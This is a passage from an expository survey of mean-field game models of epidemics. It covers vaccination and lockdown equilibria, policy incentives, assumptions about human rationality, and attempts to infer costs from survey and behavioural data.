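1. Being infected is always worse than still being susceptible. This holds just before the final time, and working backward shows that it can never have been otherwise.
2. When U equals the price c_v/w, the vaccination term is zero for any effort. The other terms are positive as long as anybody is infectious, so U is falling at that moment.
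3. To start vaccinating again, people would need U to rise through the price. Since U falls whenever it equals the price, this cannot happen.

The argument relies on lasting immunity and a constant price. If the price later fell below U, vaccination could resume.

Doncel, Gast and Gaujal also compared the equilibrium with the social optimum. In both, people vaccinate at the full rate and then stop, but people acting for themselves always stop sooner. They stop when their own gain from immunity equals the burden of vaccination. The planner also counts the infections that each newly immune person will no longer pass on, and so still finds vaccination worthwhile at that point.

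### Choosing between two protections

In Liu and Dayanıklı's model, people choose both their vaccination effort and their level of social activity, as a share of normal. A health authority issues a guideline for each health state, and people incur a cost for departing from it in either direction. The single-switch result still holds. Their proof that an equilibrium exists requires a short horizon and a vaccination cost below the infection cost.

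In their first simulations, an infectious period lasts 7 days on average, illness costs 1 per day, and the epidemic lasts 80 days. The expected cost of becoming immune by vaccination is 0.2, compared with about 7 for an infection, so people vaccinate as long as their expected future cost is above about 3 per cent of the cost of an infection. Even someone who tried to become immune by vaccination throughout the 80 days would have only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding.

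Cheap vaccination affects people's caution in two opposite ways. Like the prospect of a vaccine, it makes a susceptible person more careful for a given number of infections. But it also reduces infections, which makes going out safer. In Liu and Dayanıklı's model, the second effect was larger when everyone had access to cheap vaccination. People kept getting vaccinated for longer and went out more, and infections still fell.

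In another version, people also suffer from worry about the epidemic, in proportion to the number of infections, until they recover or become immune. They vaccinate for longer but also go out more, and the share infected rises slightly, because worry makes it worse to remain susceptible and catching the disease eventually ends the worry. This result depends on the assumption that worry ends with recovery, which would not hold for people who also worried about their relatives.

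Liu and Dayanıklı also studied three income groups, with parameters that draw on a survey in Illinois. They assume that illness and vaccination both cost poorer people more, for example because of travel and lost working time.

| Income | Cost of an infection | Expected price of immunity | Price as a share of infection cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | 7.4 | 5 | 68% |
| middle | 7 | 4.3 | 62% |
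| high | 5.6 | 3 | 54% |

The low-income group vaccinates for the shortest time, makes up for it by going out less, and still has the most infections. Making vaccination costs equal and low lengthens its vaccination period the most. With the prices in the table, people vaccinate only if they expect heavy costs from the epidemic. If the authority's guideline for infected people is 0.6 of normal activity instead of 0.9, the outbreak shrinks and nobody vaccinates. Liu and Dayanıklı rescaled the vaccination parameters to fit their model, so the ordering of the groups is more informative than the length of any vaccination period.

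They conclude that restricting infected people matters more than restricting susceptible people. With infected people at 0.4 of normal activity, nearly any guideline for susceptible people suppresses the epidemic. With infected people at 0.7, the guideline for susceptible people has to be below about 0.6 to suppress it.

Transmission in the model depends on the product of the two groups' activity levels, so the same cut by either group slows the epidemic equally. Susceptible people are careful even when their guideline is lenient, so that guideline matters less. Infected people follow theirs exactly, since they gain nothing by departing from it. The conclusion therefore assumes that people know when they are infected and that they comply. Few people are infected early on, so restricting them also places little total burden on society.

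### A lockdown for three age groups

In *Mean Field Game Approach to Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions in a Social Structure model*, Bremaud, Giraud and Ullmo (2024) ask how close a simple lockdown can come to the social optimum. They use the model of three age groups from the last section, but an infection is now weighted 100 times as heavily for a retired person as for a young one, instead of 1,000 times. R0 is about 2.9, and people who notice symptoms stay at home, so only the 10 per cent without symptoms spread the disease.

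In the model, a lockdown has three settings: the share of infected people at which it starts, the share at which it ends, and its strictness. Strictness runs from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (contacts at the lowest level the model allows). People may always be more careful than the rules require, and their choices form an equilibrium given those rules.

| Scenario | Average cost (social optimum = 100) |
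| --- | --- |
| Social optimum | 100 |
| Equilibrium with the best lockdown | between 100 and 120 |
| Equilibrium without restrictions | about 120 |
| Equilibrium with a badly chosen lockdown | above 120 |
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 266 |

So people who look after only themselves avoid most of the avoidable cost, and the price of anarchy is 1.2. In the earlier version of the model by Bremaud and Ullmo, the best lockdown removed about half of the avoidable cost that remained.

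The best lockdown is mild and long. It starts when 12 per cent of people are infected, in the second or third week, and ends almost 14 weeks into the epidemic, when 0.04 per cent are infected. Its strictness of 0.35 leaves people with at most 72 per cent of their normal willingness to meet others at work and in the community, and about 83 per cent at home. The badly chosen lockdown has a strictness of 0.8, starts at 6 per cent and ends at 1 per cent. It stops the epidemic before the population reaches herd immunity, so a second wave follows and people bear the burden of restrictions twice. With a strictness close to 1, the cost is higher than that of doing nothing.

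The planner can be more selective than any of these lockdowns. Near the peak, everyone limits contacts in households and in the community, where they might infect retired people. Limits are lighter in schools and workplaces, so the disease keeps spreading among low-risk people until the population is immune.

Young people and adults are worse off under this plan than at the equilibrium without restrictions, because they make an effort for others. In the beach example, refunding the toll made everyone better off, but here the authority would have to compensate the young and the adults separately. All the costs are assumed, and Bremaud and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. If an infection were nearly as bad for the young as for the old, letting the disease spread through schools would no longer make sense.

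### Immunity, containment or eradication

In the scenarios above, only herd immunity can end the epidemic. If a vaccine is on its way, or if the population is small and isolated, an authority has other options. Bremaud and colleagues distinguish three strategies:

- Reaching herd immunity means letting the disease spread in a controlled way. Most of the cost comes early, and after that it hardly grows.
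- Containment means keeping each infected person from infecting more than one other on average until the vaccine arrives. The cost grows steadily with the waiting time.
- Eradication means applying the strictest measures until the infected share falls below about one person in the whole population. It is expensive at first, and then the cost stops growing.

They computed the social optimum for each waiting time and found that it is always close to one of these strategies. With their main parameters, it switches from containment to herd immunity when the wait reaches about 20 weeks. The two strategies are then equally good but require quite different behaviour, so the best policy jumps. Physicists call such a change a first-order phase transition, and the freezing of water is an example.

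Suppose herd immunity has a total cost of 100, and containment has the same cost if the vaccine arrives at 20 weeks. The cost of containment is then roughly 5 a week, so an authority that expects a vaccine in 15 weeks is right to contain the disease. If the vaccine takes 40 weeks and the authority never changes course, the total cost is about 200 instead of 100. Containment is best whatever the cost of an infection if the vaccine arrives within 20 weeks, and it is never best if the vaccine takes more than about 80 weeks. In between, the best choice depends on the cost of infection and on how few cases count as eradication.

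The strategies also differ in how much coercion they need. Many people are infected on the way to herd immunity, so individuals have their own reasons to be careful. Under containment or eradication, few people are infected, so a person's incentive to distance, k i (C − U), is close to zero. The optimum is then far from any equilibrium, and Bremaud and colleagues expect that authorities would find it very hard to get people to follow it voluntarily.

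### When hospitals fill up

A policy can also jump because hospitals have limited capacity. In a model by Schnyder and colleagues, the cost of an infection rises from 100 to a higher level once the infected share passes a threshold.

If the cost of an infection is 175 when more than 10 per cent of people are infected, and lower otherwise, people distance more than they would if it were always 175. They do so because someone who falls ill after the peak gets better treatment, whereas under a constant cost, delay helps only if the person avoids infection altogether. If the higher cost is 400, people keep the infected share close to 10 per cent, and distance less than they would under a constant cost of 400.

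As the higher level rises, the peak falls gradually if people decide for themselves, but drops suddenly at a critical level if an authority minimises the average cost. In every case with a threshold, Schnyder and colleagues found exactly two locally best policies, one that accepts a high peak and one that keeps infections around or below the threshold. The two are equally good at the critical level, and near it, small differences in how governments value health and freedom lead to very different policies. Schnyder and colleagues suggest this might help explain why countries responded so differently to COVID-19. They base this on a rough calculation and decline to assign a value to an infection, which they regard as a political decision.

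Raising the threshold greatly reduces the total cost in the model. Countries started with very different numbers of intensive care beds. In April 2020, Japan had about 5 per 100,000 people, the United Kingdom 7 and Germany 34.

### An authority that anticipates the response

A real authority cannot control everybody's contacts; it can only change people's costs, and it must expect them to respond. *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics* (Aurell, Carmona, Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2022) treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which the authority commits first to a policy of guidelines and incentives. To find the best policy, the authority computes the equilibrium for each candidate policy, evaluates the outcome, and then adjusts the policy.

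Schnyder and colleagues do this for a single incentive ε, which adds (k − R0)ε to a person's payoff. A negative ε rewards people for having fewer contacts than normal and taxes them for having more. The incentive shifts the contact rate people choose by ε/2. If it costs nothing to administer, the authority can achieve the social optimum, or any other course it prefers, even if its priorities differ from the population's.

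In Schnyder and colleagues' example with R0 = 4 and α = 400, the best incentive first encourages social activity and later distancing. They compare this to Japan's "Go To" campaign of 2020, which promoted domestic tourism and later gave way to distancing policies. The campaign was meant to help tourism, so the parallel does not show that it was good epidemic policy. In the model, early encouragement makes sense only because the vaccine comes too late to matter. If a vaccine were a few months away, containment would probably be better.

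Incentives usually have costs, such as administration and the distortions that taxes cause. When Schnyder and colleagues include these costs, the authority encourages distancing earlier and avoids extreme measures at the peak. In Cho's model, an authority that has to pay for its incentives should keep discouraging infected people from making contacts even after the peak. Roy and colleagues cite simulations by Kuga and co-authors in which subsidising vaccination was sometimes counterproductive.

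The leader's calculation assumes that each policy leads to one predictable equilibrium. If people value going out more when others are out too, the same policy may lead to several equilibria, and the authority cannot tell which one it will get. The calculation also assumes that people believe the authority. Suppose it promises free vaccination next month, which makes people more careful now. Next month the authority may be tempted to break its promise to save money, and people who foresee this will not be more careful now.

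Finally, an authority cannot observe everybody's contacts, a problem economists call moral hazard. *The spread of an epidemic* describes a framework that takes this problem into account when studying incentives for lockdown and testing. An authority could in principle penalise what it does observe, such as a positive test. In the example where one infection leads to two, a fine of α would make people count the full cost of their own infection, but it would also give them a reason not to get tested.

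## Are people like this? Rationality and tests against data

An authority that sets fines or vaccine prices by solving a mean-field game relies on people responding as the equilibrium requires, and that takes more than self-interest. In a mean-field equilibrium, each person

- has a cost function that stays the same, and knows what it is;
- knows how the whole population will be distributed at every moment until the end, which in practice means knowing other people's costs too;
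- can work out the best plan against this forecast;
- sticks to the plan;
- expects the same equilibrium as everyone else, if the game has several.

Buckley and Vladimirsky (2026), in *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models*, call a similar list of assumptions "hardly fitting for most humans". Someone who is sick of staying at home after two months no longer has the costs they began with. Someone who resolves to stay in until the exams but goes to a party on Friday has dropped a good plan. Bremaud and Ullmo point out that even the models used to advise governments gave forecasts that could be trusted only for a rather short time. The public can hardly have foreseen the whole course of COVID-19.

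### Copying, or planning from a snapshot

Evolutionary game theory does without all five assumptions. Biologists developed it to explain how inherited traits spread, and others later applied it to imitation among people. In epidemic models of this type, people belong to a few groups with fixed contact rates, such as those who keep their distance and those who do not. They compare how they have fared recently and switch to the group that is doing better. If x is the share of people who keep their distance and D is the current advantage of doing so, a common form of the equation is

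dx/dt = x(1 − x)D.

When the share x is 10 per cent and D = 0.5 per week, x grows by 4.5 percentage points a week. When x = 0, it does not grow, because there is nobody to copy.

If a government announces that a vaccine will arrive next month, planners become more careful today, but imitators carry on as before because nobody's payoff has changed yet. Imitators cope better with surprises such as a new variant, because they adjust as soon as payoffs change, whereas a modeller has to compute a new equilibrium for the planners.

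In a model that Fenichel and colleagues published in 2011, people plan a fixed time ahead, assuming that the epidemic will stay as it is today, and plan again once it has changed. Hughes's pedestrians treat crowd density in the same way. This short-sightedness can make people more careful than foresight would, because they underestimate how likely they are to be infected later anyway. Suppose infection means a loss of 1000 and the risk is 1 per cent a day, but it is about to rise so steeply that a person has a 90 per cent chance of infection within 30 days. For someone who foresees this, catching the disease today adds only about 100 to the expected loss. Someone who expects the risk to stay the same puts their chance of infection at 26 per cent and the added loss at 740.

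### Why assume rationality anyway?

One defence of these assumptions is that the equilibrium is a benchmark and real behaviour will be near it. How near depends on whether the people who plan make up for the mistakes of those who do not.

In the conformity example with θ = 1/2, suppose half the population wrongly expects the average to stay at 0 and the other half knows this. The final mean is then 0.286, compared with 0.25 if everybody makes the mistake and 0.333 if nobody does. The half who plan correctly close 43 per cent of the gap between those two values, because they want to be near the others and so partly copy their error. Among the contrarians with θ = −3, correct planners offset the others' error, and half the population closes 71 per cent of the gap.

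In the vaccination example from the last section, people who respond to the risk can, up to a point, fully make up for those who refuse the vaccine. At equilibrium 47.3 per cent of people are vaccinated, even if half the population refuses, because the rest keep getting vaccinated until the risk to an unvaccinated person falls to 10 per cent. If 60 per cent refuse, at most 40 per cent can be vaccinated and the risk stays at 31 per cent or more. The benchmark is therefore more reliable when people want to do the opposite of what others do than when they imitate each other.

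Another defence, also raised for the cylinder experiment, is that people learn the equilibrium by practice. People can't practise for a new disease, but they face the same choice about influenza vaccination every year. Even so, Buckley and Vladimirsky cite a 2013 study by Parker and colleagues as evidence that people often disregard others' decisions when deciding whether to get vaccinated. This is good evidence against conscious strategy but weaker evidence against learning, because a person who skips the vaccine after several winters without influenza is responding to other people's vaccinations without thinking about them.

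An equilibrium is a convenient target for policy because nobody gains by departing from it, so the authority has less to police. But this only works for people who respond to incentives as calculated. Buckley and Vladimirsky warn that a policy chosen on the assumption that everybody optimises could have significant consequences in a population where many do not, and their model gives an idea of how large the difference can be.

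### Optimisers, reckless people and followers

The modelled epidemic lasts 100 days, starts with 0.5 per cent of people infected and has an R0 of 4.5. People are infectious for 10 days on average and then immune for 90. The daily death rate among infected people doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent as the infected share rises from 15 to 25 per cent and hospitals come under strain. A healthy person would ideally have 5 contacts a day and an infected person 3.

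The population contains up to three types, which differ only in how they behave while susceptible. Reckless people keep having 5 contacts a day. Followers have as many contacts as the average susceptible person. Optimisers play the equilibrium, taking the other types into account.

| Population | Highest share infected at once | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all reckless | 49.6% | 2.08% |
| all optimisers | 27% | 1.42% |
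| half reckless, half optimisers | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| half reckless, a quarter followers, a quarter optimisers | 41.6% | 1.9% |
| half reckless, half optimisers, with switching between types | 40.6% | not given |
| all optimisers at first, with switching between all three types | 38.3% | not given |

When half the population optimises, the peak falls by 52 per cent of the difference between the first two rows, only slightly more than the optimisers' share of the population. Optimisers cut their contacts further at the peak when more people are reckless, but each further cut is harder on them than the last, and those who catch the disease return to their preferred number of contacts.

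The followers are careless at first because most of the people they copy are reckless. Many of the reckless soon catch the disease, and from about day 18 the optimisers outnumber them among those still susceptible. The followers then become careful too. Buckley and Vladimirsky note that this partly depends on the assumption that followers copy only other susceptible people. If they also copied people who had recovered and were going out freely, they would be less careful.

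In the last row, people switch from their type to each of the others at a rate of 1/30 a day, so they keep the same type for 15 days on average. This raises the peak from 27 to 38.3 per cent and undoes half the benefit of optimising, even though the optimisers know that they will lapse and allow for it. In another version, optimisers are more likely to become reckless the more enjoyment they have given up. They therefore hold back less in the early weeks to avoid becoming frustrated, and more people are infected between about day 15 and day 35.

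These numbers depend on invented preferences. People get about 4.5 fewer units of enjoyment from a sick day than from a healthy one, so they lose 45 units in an average illness. Death carries a penalty of 100, plus the enjoyment lost over the rest of the 100 days. Since only about 1 per cent of infected people die when hospitals are not under strain, the risk of death adds only about 3 units to the expected loss from infection. The optimisers are therefore mainly avoiding ten unpleasant days, and people who were more afraid of dying would presumably bring the peak below 27 per cent. Buckley and Vladimirsky describe the model as primarily qualitative and call comparing it with data from past epidemics an important next step.

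One could also call the reckless people optimisers who do not mind being ill. Buckley and Vladimirsky think such explanations would be of little practical use for epidemics. They also ask whether anyone can infer people's costs from their behaviour.

### From behaviour back to costs

So far the costs have been given and the task was to find the distribution. The inverse problem is to observe the distribution and infer the costs, and it often has more than one answer. On the beach with V(x) = x, the equilibrium density is 1.5 − x. An observer who knows this density but not people's preferences could explain it in at least two ways:

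| | Cost of the walk | Cost of crowding | Density at the water and at the back | The same, with twice as many visitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation 1 | x | m | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| Explanation 2 | −ln(1.5 − x) | ln m | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 and 1 |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly because each gives every spot the same total cost. For any cost that rises with density, some cost of walking makes the total equal everywhere. The two explanations make different predictions only for a day with more or fewer visitors.

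The same problem affects models of social influence. A crowd with target 1 and θ = 1/2 moves exactly like a crowd with target 2/3 and no conformity, because everyone in both crowds aims for 2/3. If a campaign moves both targets by 0.3, the final mean moves by 0.1 in the first crowd and 0.15 in the second.

*Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games* (2025) contains a theorem that, for games with a quadratic cost of effort, measurements for every permitted initial distribution and every final cost determine both the running cost and the cost of effort. On the beach, collecting such data would mean watching on many different days. Few observers of real crowds can vary the starting point and the goal at will.

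An earlier paper, *Inverse problems for mean field games* (2022), proves that the costs are identifiable if an empty place has no cost, and argues that this condition is necessary. The beach example violates it, since people have to walk to a spot even if nobody else is there. Other results need data that are hard to get. *Reconstructing a state-independent cost function in a mean-field game model* (2024) recovers the running cost from the value function, which gives expected costs, but a camera above a crowd records only positions. *Unique determination of cost functions in a multipopulation mean field game model* (Ren, Soedjak and Wang, 2023) shows that when there are several populations, data on one of them can be enough to determine some simple forms of cost, under mild conditions on how the groups affect each other.

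In practice, researchers assume some parts of the model and infer the rest. Yan and colleagues treat the cost of effort, the response to crowding and the noise as known, and infer only how attractive each place is from partial and noisy observations. They also penalise some candidate cost functions, a standard way to keep an algorithm from fitting noise in the data. In the beach example, knowing the response to crowding would rule out one of the two explanations.

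### Fitting the past and predicting something new

Inferring costs is worthwhile because it can help predict how people will behave when circumstances change. Bremaud and Ullmo explain that in an epidemic, biology more or less fixes the recovery rate, but the contact rate depends on how people behave, which changes in response to the epidemic. A contact rate fitted to one month is therefore of little use for predicting the next. How much people dislike illness and isolation may stay the same throughout, so a modeller could fit these costs to early data and compute how contacts will change. Bremaud and Ullmo did not do this fitting.

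Yang, Ye and colleagues showed in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (2017) that a special kind of mean-field game reduces to a planning problem with a single decision-maker. This let them use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour. They learned both the rewards and the law of motion from real data, and reported the first empirical test of a mean-field game on a social-media population.

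Thöni, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games*, estimate a game's parameters from only the observed path of the population, without data on anybody's actions or costs. A modeller first chooses the form of the game. A neural network then proposes the parameters, a solver computes the equilibrium, and the difference between this equilibrium and the data is used to correct the network.

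The correction has to include the feedback between people. In the conformity example, raising the target by 0.3 directly raises the final mean by 0.075. People then expect a higher mean and go further, which multiplies the effect by 4/3, to 0.1. Thöni and colleagues do the same calculation for a whole path, using only the equilibrium and not the steps by which the solver reached it. Their proofs assume that plain iteration converges, so there is only one equilibrium for people to expect.

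On simulated data, the method recovers parameters well, but it cannot separate parameters that always appear together. In one test game, about attacks on computers, the intensity of attacks appears only as a multiplier of the rate at which an attack succeeds. An intensity of 0.6 with a success rate of 0.3 has the same effect as an intensity of 0.3 with a success rate of 0.6, so Thöni and colleagues fixed the intensity in advance.

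Thöni and colleagues tested the model on the weekly share of positive influenza tests in US states, with 279 seasons of 30 weeks each. They fitted it to earlier seasons and predicted later ones. The model captured the size and length of the peaks, and the average error was small, though its standard deviation was three times as large. The share of positive tests is only a rough stand-in for the share of people infected, and the data do not include susceptible or recovered people. For influenza, they did not compare the game with a model without planning, so an ordinary SIR model might have done as well.

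They did make this comparison for New York's bicycle-sharing scheme. From arrivals and departures, they reconstructed how the population was spread over five stations in Midtown Manhattan and the rest of the network between 6:00 and 20:00. In the model without planning, people move between these six places at certain rates. In the game, people can deviate from these rates but are penalised for doing so, dislike going to crowded stations, and have preferences about where to be at the end of the day. The table shows the errors, multiplied by 1,000, on days not used to fit the models.

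| Rates | Planning | Adjustable numbers | Error on weekdays | Error on weekends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| constant | no | 30 | 1.32 | 3.09 |
| constant | yes | 38 | 0.77 | 3.14 |
| changing steadily over the day | no | 60 | 0.83 | 3.07 |
| changing steadily over the day | yes | 68 | 0.73 | 3.18 |
| changing steadily over the day | yes, with flexible costs | thousands | 0.67 | 3.19 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence for the game, which does slightly better with 38 adjustable parameters than the other model does with 60. But planning reduces the weekday error by 42 per cent if the rates are constant and by only 12 per cent if they can change steadily. The comparison leaves out a model without planning whose rates vary freely over the day, and such a model could also reproduce the morning and evening rush.

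The flexible costs in the last row lower the weekday error by 19 per cent compared with the third row, but they can change with the time of day and with the population. This removes part of the reason for using a game, because fitting preferences that can change to match the data is not very different from fitting a changing contact rate.

Every model fails at weekends. The game's errors are more than four times as large as on weekdays, and the models without planning do slightly better than the game. All of them had learned the weekday commute, so they predicted commuting on both a rainy Saturday and a sunny Sunday when people rode for leisure. The game can predict how people respond to new circumstances if their preferences stay the same, but on Sundays their preferences are different.

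Thöni and colleagues also simulated the announced closure of a station from 14:45 to 17:30, a change that the game should be good at predicting. In the game, people start to avoid the station before it closes, whereas in the other model they don't react until 14:45. No station actually closed, so the simulation doesn't show which model is right. Records of real closures announced in advance would provide a much stronger test than another month of weekday data.

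### Asking people in Illinois

Researchers can ask people about their costs instead of inferring them from behaviour. *Incorporating Authority Perception, Economic Status, and Behavioral Response in Infectious Disease Control* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an online survey, run in Illinois between November 2024 and March 2025, to set parameters for six groups, one for each combination of three income levels and two attitudes to authority. The paper reports 8,991 respondents, but the six groups add up to 5,444.

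"Followers" in their model dislike departing from the official guideline on social activity, and "indifferents" dislike any reduction in their normal social life. Both groups also choose how much effort to put into getting vaccinated. The model penalizes this effort quadratically, so the effort tapers off gradually.

The model compares three guidelines, given as a share of normal activity:

| Guideline | For infected people | For everyone else | Fall in the peak, by group | Largest gap between low-income indifferents and high-income followers |
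| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| permissive | 0.9 | 0.9 | | 3.9 points |
| aimed at the infected | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.1 to 5.0 points | 2.8 points |
| strict | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.9 to 9.4 points | 3.9 points |

The strict guideline lowers infections most, but under it followers put less effort into vaccination than indifferents. Indifferents also go out more, because the followers' caution protects them. The guideline aimed at infected people does the most to narrow the gap between the groups. If everyone were a follower, infection peaks would be 2.0 to 2.3 points lower even under the permissive guideline. Liu and colleagues conclude that building trust matters a great deal. Making vaccination equally cheap for all lowers the peaks by less than one point.

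Some of these findings follow from how the researchers set the parameters. The transmission rate is 0.4 for low-income groups and 0.3 for high-income groups, so we should expect poorer people to be infected more often. The finding that cheaper vaccination has little effect depends on how slowly the vaccine works in the model. Halving the price for low-income indifferents raises their greatest effort by 0.049, which suggests that it was about 0.05 before. At that level, only about 4 per cent of susceptible people become immune in a month, and about twice as many do after the price cut. Liu and colleagues chose the vaccine's effectiveness to give realistic infection levels rather than measuring it. When they more than tripled it, vaccination rose substantially and infections fell in every group.

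The survey is a rough guide to people's costs. Liu and colleagues classified liberals as followers and conservatives as indifferents because conservatives more often distrusted the government. But among middle-income people who gave reasons for not being vaccinated or boosted, only 26 per cent of conservatives mentioned this distrust, compared with 11 per cent of liberals. The differences in treatment costs between income groups rest on 12 answers. About 80 per cent of conservatives who had had COVID-19 said that they reduced their contacts while ill, yet in the model infected indifferents keep 97 per cent of their normal activity. For both to be true, those who cut back must have done so by only about 4 per cent on average.

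The survey therefore gives better evidence of which group has higher costs than of how high those costs are. Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not hold outside Illinois or in other years. A fair test would fix the parameters now and compare the predicted vaccination and infection rates of the six groups with the rates observed in a later season.
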